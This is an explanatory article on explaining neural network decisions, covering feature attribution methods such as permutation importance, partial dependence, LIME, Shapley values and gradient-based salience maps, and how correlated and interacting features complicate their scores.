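# Explaining Neural Network Decisions: Feature Impact, Salience Maps and the Problem of Correlated Factors

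## Classifiers, features and two kinds of dependence

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into good and bad risks, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples with known answers. A trained network can be accurate even though no one, including its builders, can tell from the weights why it made a particular decision. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain the decision afterwards, usually with a list of numbers that divides the credit for it among the pieces of information that went into it.

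### What goes in and what comes out

A bank might use a classifier that takes three numbers about each loan applicant: yearly income, total debt, and late payments over the past five years. Each of these inputs is called a feature. The classifier outputs an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank lends only when that probability is above 0.60. For an applicant with an income of $30,000, debts of $20,000 and three late payments, the output is 0.45, so the bank refuses the loan. The rule linking those figures to 0.45 came from the training procedure, not from anyone at the bank. The procedure adjusted the classifier's weights until the outputs matched what past borrowers had done as closely as it could get them to.

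An image classifier works the same way but has far more features. *CheXNet* (2017) describes a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Its training data came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays with labels for up to 14 diseases. Each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them. CheXNet also produces a heatmap of the areas that most indicate pneumonia. A picture like this, which shows the scores of an image's pixels or regions, is called a salience map.

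### Feature scores and baselines

A feature score, usually called an attribution in research papers, is the number an explanation method gives a feature to state its share in a decision. The method divides up the gap between the classifier's output and a baseline, which is a reference input or average output. If the average applicant gets 0.75 and the refused applicant fell 30 points short, an explanation might attribute 5 of those points to income, 15 to debt and 10 to late payments. Against the average successful applicant, who gets 0.85, the same applicant fell 40 points short, and the shares will generally change even though the classifier and the decision have not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred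 copy of the image. The Shapley value, the best-known rule for dividing the gap, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

A single-factor explanation gives each feature its own score and leaves out combinations of features. Lenders have long given reasons in much the same form. Fannie Mae's *Adverse Action Form*, a template refusal letter from the US mortgage company, has separate boxes for income, employment and credit history. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offers lenders a similar checklist in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Numerical scores are now routine in finance too. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms surveyed already used AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that 81% of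 those users applied some explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values.

Scores can describe one decision or a whole model, and people often confuse the two. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate the difference with a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A whole-model method gives age one fixed score, while a method for single decisions gives it a different score for each patient. These scores can differ greatly. Late payments may matter a great deal across all the bank's applicants but not at all for an applicant whose record equals the baseline. For images, a whole-model score per pixel is close to meaningless because the same pixel shows a rib in one patient and a lung in the next, so salience maps nearly always concern a single image.

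### What people want the scores for

Haufe and colleagues sort the uses of explanations into three groups. The first is checking a model and its data. A radiologist will tend to trust a cancer diagnosis if the explanation highlights tissue that looks cancerous to a trained eye, and to distrust it if the highlighted area has nothing to do with cancer. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how a chest X-ray classifier can learn to read the code that a hospital's scanner stamps in the corner of every image. The classifier then does well on X-rays from that hospital but fails without warning at a clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none. A feature like this, which is associated with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

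People also use scores to learn about the world. If a network predicts a disease from thousands of genes, the genes with high scores might be worth studying in a laboratory.

The last use is finding out what to change. A refused applicant wants to know what would get them accepted, and "increase your salary" is the right kind of answer. But the applicant could be asking how to change the classifier's output or how to change the real outcome, and changing the inputs may do only the first. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a condition causes a symptom, and treating the symptom may well lower the predicted risk without affecting the condition.

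Haufe and colleagues compare three reasonable questions about a model and judge that no single explanation answers them all. A regulator asks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician asks whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer asks which features a model uses at all, so as to drop the rest. Much of the difficulty comes from the ways features depend on one another.

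### Correlation and interaction

Two features are correlated when knowing one tells you something about the other. This is a property of the data. People with high incomes may tend to have larger mortgages, whatever a bank's classifier does with the two figures. Interaction is a property of the model, and it means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If $20,000 of debt lowers the predicted probability by 5 points for a high earner and 30 points for a low earner, debt and income interact in that classifier, even if they are unrelated in the population. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) defines a set of features as interacting when the model cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out one of those features. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, state that interaction in this sense does not refer to correlation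 between the inputs.

Interaction and correlation can each occur without the other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, imagine an exam in which doing the homework adds 4 points and studying for at least ten hours adds another 4. The effects add, so the features don't interact, but they are correlated because 75% of students do both or neither. A modified version of this exam shows the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, and students earn 8 points for doing both and nothing otherwise, the features are uncorrelated. They now interact, because homework is worth 8 points to a student who studied and nothing to one who did not.

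| | Correlation, no interaction | Interaction, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Did neither | 37.5% of students, 0 points | 25% of students, 0 points |
| Homework only | 12.5%, 4 points | 25%, 0 points |
| Study only | 12.5%, 4 points | 25%, 0 points |
| Did both | 37.5%, 8 points | 25%, 8 points |
| Variation in points that homework alone accounts for | 75% | 33% |
| Variation that study alone accounts for | 75% | 33% |
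| Variation that the two together account for | 100% | 100% |

In the first exam, the features' separate contributions add up to 150% because each feature can partly replace the other. In the second, they add up to 67%, and the remaining third comes from the two features in combination. Homework scores 75% in the first exam and 33% in the second when measured by how well it predicts alone, but 25% and 67% when measured by how much the prediction loses without it. All these figures are correct, although the two methods rank the exams in opposite order.

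Explanations of a single decision have the same problem. Suppose a student who did both got 8 points, and we compare this student with one who did neither. The features play equal parts, so an even split gives each of them 4 points in both exams. But without studying, the student would have lost 4 points in the first exam and all 8 in the second. Butler and colleagues note that a reader cannot detect an interaction from the scores alone.

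Correlation can also hide a feature's effect instead of producing overlap. König and colleagues replace the study hours with a review session that adds 2 points and that students who did their homework tend to skip. Attendance alone then predicts nothing, because attendees and absentees both average 3 points. Its effect appears only when homework is also known. A closely related case is the suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the outcome alone but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Correlation and interaction can also cancel each other out. König and colleagues construct a case with both in which each feature alone explains half the variation and the two together explain all of it, just as they would if the features were neither correlated nor interacting.

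Real data usually contain both kinds of dependence. In data on California house prices, König and colleagues find that longitude and latitude score highest when features are measured by how much worse predictions get without them. Most of that score comes from interaction, since fixing a location takes both coordinates. Nearness to the ocean scores low, although it predicts prices well by itself, because the other features can replace it. Even the lenders' checklists include a reason that combines two features, since both forms have a single box for debts that are excessive "in relation to income".

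### Why equally accurate networks can rely on different features

Suppose that in the bank's records every applicant with high debt also has late payments, and nobody else does. A classifier that uses only debt, one that uses only late payments and one that averages the two can then give identical outputs for every past applicant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those records, and all three classifiers make the same errors there. Developers usually test on cases from the same source, where the two features still go together, so testing won't reveal the difference either. The classifiers can be told apart only with an applicant who has one feature without the other, such as high debt but no late payments. Real correlations are looser than this, but the classifiers can still be hard to tell apart. If the two features disagree in 2% of cases, a classifier that uses one and a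 classifier that uses the other can differ in accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

When features are redundant, which one a network uses can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the procedure returns one of them. They distinguish it from failures in which the shortcut carries information that the proper features lack. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, perhaps with knowledge not in the photograph, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use them, and retraining on them would bring the same fault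 back.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) deliberately uses training images in which colour, shape and scale predict the answer equally well, then tests the network on images in which these cues conflict to find out which one it adopted. Networks do not seem to use every available cue. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when two features each predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to recover from the trained network (colour rather than shape, and shape rather than texture). The other feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training. So the choice is not purely random, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which networks preferred the less predictive of two features.

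Chest X-rays provide a real example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in the image is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses test images in which 13.9% of those with a drain label show a collapsed lung, compared with 7.3% of the rest. The true link is probably weaker, because a program labelled the drains in patients without the disease and missed some. The paper also describes an earlier study of a network trained on the same collection, which scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. On this scale, 1 means that the network always ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, and 0.5 is guessing. The paper's own classifiers, built on a different network, scored 0.840 and 0.812. The comparison is loose,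 but it is consistent with the idea that two networks can rely on drains to very different degrees.

Classifiers can also use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image-editing model to add signs of one disease to healthy X-rays, and the classifiers it tested changed their predictions for the other diseases too. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs shifted the prediction for hernia. Some of this effect may come from unintended changes the editing model made to the images.

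A faithful explanation, one that describes what the model computes, should therefore give different scores for two networks that rely on different features, even if the networks agree on every test patient. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, saw such differences among 100 retrainings of the same network, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports them on credit data. These differences matter little to someone checking one particular network, since the score concerns that network, but they are a serious problem for someone trying to learn about the disease. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that different families of classifier reached similar accuracy on tumour data with substantially different top-ranked genes.

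### Four views

Researchers have responded in four ways. Some hold that a score is meaningful only once its author has decided whether it should describe the model or the data, because the two can differ when features are correlated. Others, including Haufe and colleagues, hold that interpreting a feature's score requires knowing the causal relationships behind the data. A third group wants to explain features together, with scores for pairs or larger sets wherever a model combines them. The most sceptical group would not rely on single-factor scores at all. They can point to a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, that no method can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements at once.

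## How the impact of each feature is measured

Four measures are common for classifiers that take numbers as input, such as the bank's. Permutation importance and partial dependence describe a whole model, while LIME and Shapley values explain a single decision. All four work by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes, so they apply to any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. Their shared difficulty is that removing a feature means replacing its value with another, and the usual ways of choosing that value ignore the feature's correlation with other features.

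### Permutation importance

One way to test whether a classifier relies on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values and count the extra mistakes. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced this measure for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree sorts a case by a chain of yes-or-no questions about its features. Breiman shuffled one column of the data, so that each case received another case's value for that feature but kept its own values for the rest. The score was the percentage by which the error rate rose.

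Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a version for any model and any measure of error:

importance of x₁ = E[L(yᵇ, f(x₁ᵃ, x₂ᵇ))] ÷ E[L(y, f(x₁, x₂))]

Here f is the model, x₁ the feature of interest, x₂ all the other features, y the true outcome, L the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E an average over cases. In the top half of the fraction, the feature's value comes from one randomly chosen case, a, and everything else from another, b. If shuffling income raises the bank's error rate from 10% to 15%, income scores 1.5. A score of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Scores below 1 can occur when a model has learned a relationship the wrong way round, so it predicts better with shuffled values than with real ones.

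Breiman tested the measure on a random forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only this issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16.

In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 2 scored highest, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced this to 29.4%, while adding the lower-scoring variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two features are identical, the trees use each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though a forest that already has one gains nothing from the other.

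The score therefore measures how much a particular trained model relies on a feature, which can differ from how much anyone needs the feature to make good predictions. For the bank classifier that uses only debt, late payments score exactly 1, even though they predict repayment as well as debt does. To address this, Fisher and colleagues compute the highest and lowest score a feature gets among all the models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending that is calculated with a secret formula. They studied models that reproduce COMPAS scores fairly accurately and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion depends on at least one of their models relying on these features as much as COMPAS does. They could not compute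 the range of scores for neural networks.

The shuffling step treats features as independent. It is meant to break the link between income and repayment, but it also breaks the link between income and every other feature. An applicant with a $600,000 mortgage may be assigned an income of $15,000. The classifier's mistakes on such applicants count towards the score, although the bank may never have seen one.

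### Partial dependence

Permutation importance does not show whether a higher income raises or lowers the output. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, proposed a curve that does. To draw it for income, set every past applicant's income to $20,000, leave their other features alone, run the classifier on all of them and average the outputs. Then repeat this at $30,000, $40,000 and so on, and plot the averages. In symbols:

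PD(z) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(z, rᵢ)

Here z is the chosen value, N is the number of cases and rᵢ stands for the remaining features of case i.

The partial dependence curve fully describes a feature's effect if the model adds that effect to the effects of the other features, or multiplies it by them. With other kinds of interaction, the curve can mislead because it shows an average. Suppose again that $20,000 of debt lowers the predicted probability of repayment by 5 points for high earners and 30 points for low earners. If the bank has equal numbers of each, the curve shows a drop of 17.5 points, which is too large for high earners and too small for low earners.

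Plotting two features together can show how the effect of one depends on the other, which separate curves cannot show. Friedman trained a model on 13,317 garnets to predict how much titanium dioxide each contained. Gallium and zirconium were the most influential features, and their joint plot showed that neither had much effect when the other was at its lowest values.

The method assumes that features are independent when it gives every applicant the same income, whatever their other features. Friedman considered averaging only over the cases that actually have the chosen value, but objected that the curve would then pick up the effects of correlated features. In the exam example, homework and study each add 4 points, and 75% of students do both or neither. For a model that predicts these points exactly, partial dependence gives an average of 6 points with homework and 2 without, and the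 difference of 4 is what homework adds. Averaging only over the students who actually did or didn't do their homework gives 7 points with homework and 1 without. This difference is 6 because it includes some of the effect of the studying that tends to go with homework.

All four combinations of homework and study occur in that exam, so the model's outputs for them are based on data from real students. If every student did both or neither, partial dependence would still average in the model's outputs for students who did only one, and there would be no data to check those outputs against.

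### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one case. LIME fits a simple model there, as follows:

1. Describe the case by parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
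2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random. The number of parts to keep is also random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give copies that resemble the original more weight, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the parts present. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

The fitted model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

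The sum runs over the copies z. D(z) is the distance between copy z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in the explanation. In a table of numbers, a removed value must be replaced, for example with the feature's average.

LIME's best-known demonstration used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this shortcut, which is of the same kind as the scanner codes on X-rays.

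Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took around ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the method can't reveal reasons that don't correspond to any part of the input. For example, removing patches of a photograph won't show that a classifier labels sepia-toned images as retro. They also note that no linear model will be faithful if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, although the size of the fitting errors gives some warning.

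LIME treats features as independent in the second step, where it removes parts without regard to which normally occur together. Even if "Posting" and "Host" nearly always appear in the same messages, a copy that keeps "Posting" is as likely to lose "Host" as any other given word. The closeness weights don't correct this, because they depend on how much of the original a copy keeps, not on whether such a message could exist.

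### Shapley values

Methods that remove one feature at a time can fail when features can replace each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer certain, so a one-at-a-time method gives both a score of zero, even though these two values are the whole reason the answer is true.

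Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution was to consider every subset of features and use the Shapley value to divide the credit among the features. Lloyd Shapley published this value in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For a classifier, the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between the output and the baseline.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses only income and debt, and its output is the probability that the lender will refuse the loan. For one applicant the probability is 0.20 with nothing revealed, 0.35 with only income revealed, 0.50 with only debt revealed and 0.80 with both. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

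| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.375 |

Income gets 0.225 and debt 0.375. Together they make 0.60, the full distance from 0.20 to 0.80.

With n features there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Many of them reveal the same features before feature i, so the usual formula groups them:

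φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are revealed. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. For example, if income is one of three features, it comes first in 2 of the 6 orders, so its contribution to the empty set has a weight of one third.

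If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probability that "1 OR 1" is true is 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 once either is revealed. The two values share this increase of 1/4 equally, so each has an impact of 1/8.

### What the axioms settle

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline.
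- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because the first combined completeness with the null-player condition.

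The loan example illustrates the proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Revealing income alone adds 0.15 to the baseline, and revealing debt alone adds 0.30. Revealing both adds 0.60, which is 0.15 more than the sum of the two. The proof treats income's 0.15, debt's 0.30 and the 0.15 surplus as separate games. In the first, debt adds nothing, so the null-player axiom gives it zero and completeness gives income all 0.15. The second game gives debt 0.30 in the same way. In the third, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them 0.075. By additivity, the scores from the three games are summed, which again gives income 0.225 and debt 0.375. As Sarpong and Commey explain, any set of values v(S) breaks down into simple games like these, so the axioms determine the scores for any number of features.

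In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a different set of axioms. The most important is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other features, that feature's score must not fall. They call the resulting scores SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small models of disease risk to show that older measures for decision trees violate consistency. In the first model, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Saabas's earlier method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. The first tree splits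 on fever first, and a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. The second splits on cough first, and the same patient gets 40 for fever and 25 for cough. Cough has a larger effect in the second model but a smaller score, because the method considers features only in the order the tree splits on them. The Shapley values for this patient are 30 for each symptom in the first model, and 30 for fever and 35 for cough in the second.

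Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. This is some evidence that the Shapley division matches intuition, but the symptoms in this tree are interchangeable, so hardly any other answer would be natural.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine how to turn the values v(S) into scores, but not how to obtain v(S). Most classifiers can't run with an input missing, so to get the 0.35 for income alone, someone has to decide what to enter for debt. If a different choice produced 0.45, the scores would be 0.275 for income and 0.325 for debt. These also add up to 0.60 and satisfy every axiom.

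Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the revealed values. With an income of $30,000 revealed, the debts to fill in are those of people who earn $30,000. This is conditional filling-in. It is hard to compute, because few past applicants match on several features at once, so they then approximate it in two steps:

E[f(x) | x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest])

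Here x_S stands for the revealed values and X_rest for the unrevealed features. The first approximation draws the unrevealed values from the whole population, regardless of the revealed ones (marginal filling-in). Shapley scores treat features as independent at this step, which Lundberg and Lee label as an assumption. They list LIME among the earlier methods that make the same assumption. The second approximation replaces the unrevealed features with their averages, which is exact only if the model is linear in them.

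Štrumbelj and Kononenko depart further from the data by treating all possible values of an unrevealed feature as equally likely, so a level of debt found in one applicant in a thousand counts as much as a typical one. Their earlier method avoided filling in values, but it required retraining the classifier on every subset of features, and the resulting scores describe all those classifiers together instead of the one that made the decision.

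### Reducing the cost

Computing exact Shapley values requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Three features have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Each v(S) is an average over many runs of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. To avoid evaluating every subset, Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over a random sample of feature orders. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

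KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets more out of each run of the classifier by estimating all the scores at once. It fits a linear model to altered copies of the case, as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the n features has the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a fit to all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match the baseline and the actual output and so guarantees completeness. Among the other copies, those that keep very few or nearly all of the features count most. With ten features, a copy that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five.

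In the loan example, the choice of weights changes the scores. Suppose LIME halves a copy's weight for each feature removed and uses no complexity penalty. Fitting a linear model to 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80 then gives income 0.25 and debt 0.40. These scores add up to 0.65 instead of 0.60, and the fitted model predicts 0.78 for the applicant instead of 0.80. KernelSHAP's weights give 0.225 for income and 0.375 for debt. With many features, KernelSHAP fits only a sample of the subsets, so its scores are estimates. It normally uses marginal filling-in, so it also relies on the independence assumption.

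TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, avoids sampling but works only for models made of decision trees. Whether a case reaches a particular end point, or leaf, of a tree depends only on the features tested along the way. The algorithm can therefore go down the tree once, tracking what proportion of the feature subsets of each size would reach each leaf, instead of going through the subsets one by one. Additivity then allows the scores from separate trees to be summed. For n features and T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of up to D tests, the work grows as T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ⁿ. With 100 features and trees ten tests deep, this replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree model of this size in 0.08 seconds. Neural networks have no equally fast exact method, so their users rely on sampling,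 KernelSHAP or gradient-based approximations.

TreeSHAP's original way of handling unrevealed features partly accounts for correlation and partly ignores it. When a tree splits on an unrevealed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Friedman had used the same procedure to compute partial dependence, which ignores correlation, whereas Lundberg and colleagues present it as an estimate of the conditional average. Which description fits better depends on the order of the tree's splits. Suppose income is revealed and debt is not. If the tree splits on income first, the weights for the debt branches come from applicants in the same income group. If it splits on debt first, they come from all applicants, as though debt and income were independent. Two trees that give every applicant the same output can therefore produce different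 scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP still offer this option but use marginal filling-in by default.

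## How salience maps are made

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2 to the power of 50,000 subsets of pixels, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute and even sampled ones are slow. Most methods for images either hide whole regions or use the network's internal values, and the second approach can score every pixel in a few passes. Salience here means how much part of an image contributes to the network's output, not how much it stands out to the eye. The code that a scanner stamps in the corner of an X-ray is easy to overlook, but it can have the highest score in the image.

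### The plain gradient

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make salience maps for deep image networks. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image, w is a list with one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score:

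w = ∂S_c/∂I, computed at I = I₀

A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the map shows the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring signs:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes all of these derivatives in a single pass from the output back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues applied a similar technique to Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

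A pixel gets a high score if a small change to it would alter the output a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from examples of object locations. They also had to extend the highlighted areas to nearby pixels of similar colour, because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

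The gradient describes how the network's output would change if the image changed, not what the image contains. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates this with a linear classifier, where a pixel's score depends only on its weight and so can be high even if what the pixel helps detect is absent. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value avoids this.

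Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the network's output for "barbell". SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with small random changes.

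### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that fully determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output. This is called saturation, and it can also happen in an image network. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "dog", a little more hardly changes the output.

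Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black image as the baseline, this means brightening the picture from black to normal in small steps and computing the gradient at each step. Each pixel's score is its average gradient times its difference from black. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to bring the result within 5% of the exact integral.

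In the example with baseline 0, the input along the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1/2. The difference from the baseline is 2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Average gradient on the path to x = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2/3 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 |
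| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The method satisfies completeness, so when there is only one feature, it receives the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of 1, that difference is 0, so the score is 0, the same as the plain gradient gives.

When a model has several features, the baseline also affects how much credit each one gets. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, with both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline.

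For the same reason, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores 0. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, the pocket of air that marks a collapsed lung scores close to 0, however much the network relies on it. A grey baseline has the same problem with grey pixels. A variant called expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images, so the result doesn't depend on any one shade.

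Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or random noise. A near-zero output alone isn't enough. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the alteration in the map. Sarpong and Commey add that the path from an all-zero baseline can start with inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

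The straight path from the baseline to the image is also a choice. Any smooth path between them gives scores that add up correctly, but different paths can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of alternatives.

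Integrated Gradients is not the only reasonable method. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature that equals 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

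### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach, which is usually called LRP. It passes the output itself back through the network and divides it up at every layer. A network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. LRP starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output. Each unit k then shares its relevance R_k among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

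R_{i←k} = R_k × (a_i × w_ik) / Σ_h (a_h × w_hk)

Here a_i is the activation (output) of unit i, w_ik is the weight on its connection to k, and the sum runs over all the inputs h of unit k. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them. Repeating this down to the first layer gives each pixel a score.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.60 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, for a total of 4. The inputs then receive 0.45, 0.30 and −0.15, which add up to 0.60. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. If it holds at every layer, the pixel scores add up to the network's output. In practice, some relevance can go to the constants that units add to their sums.

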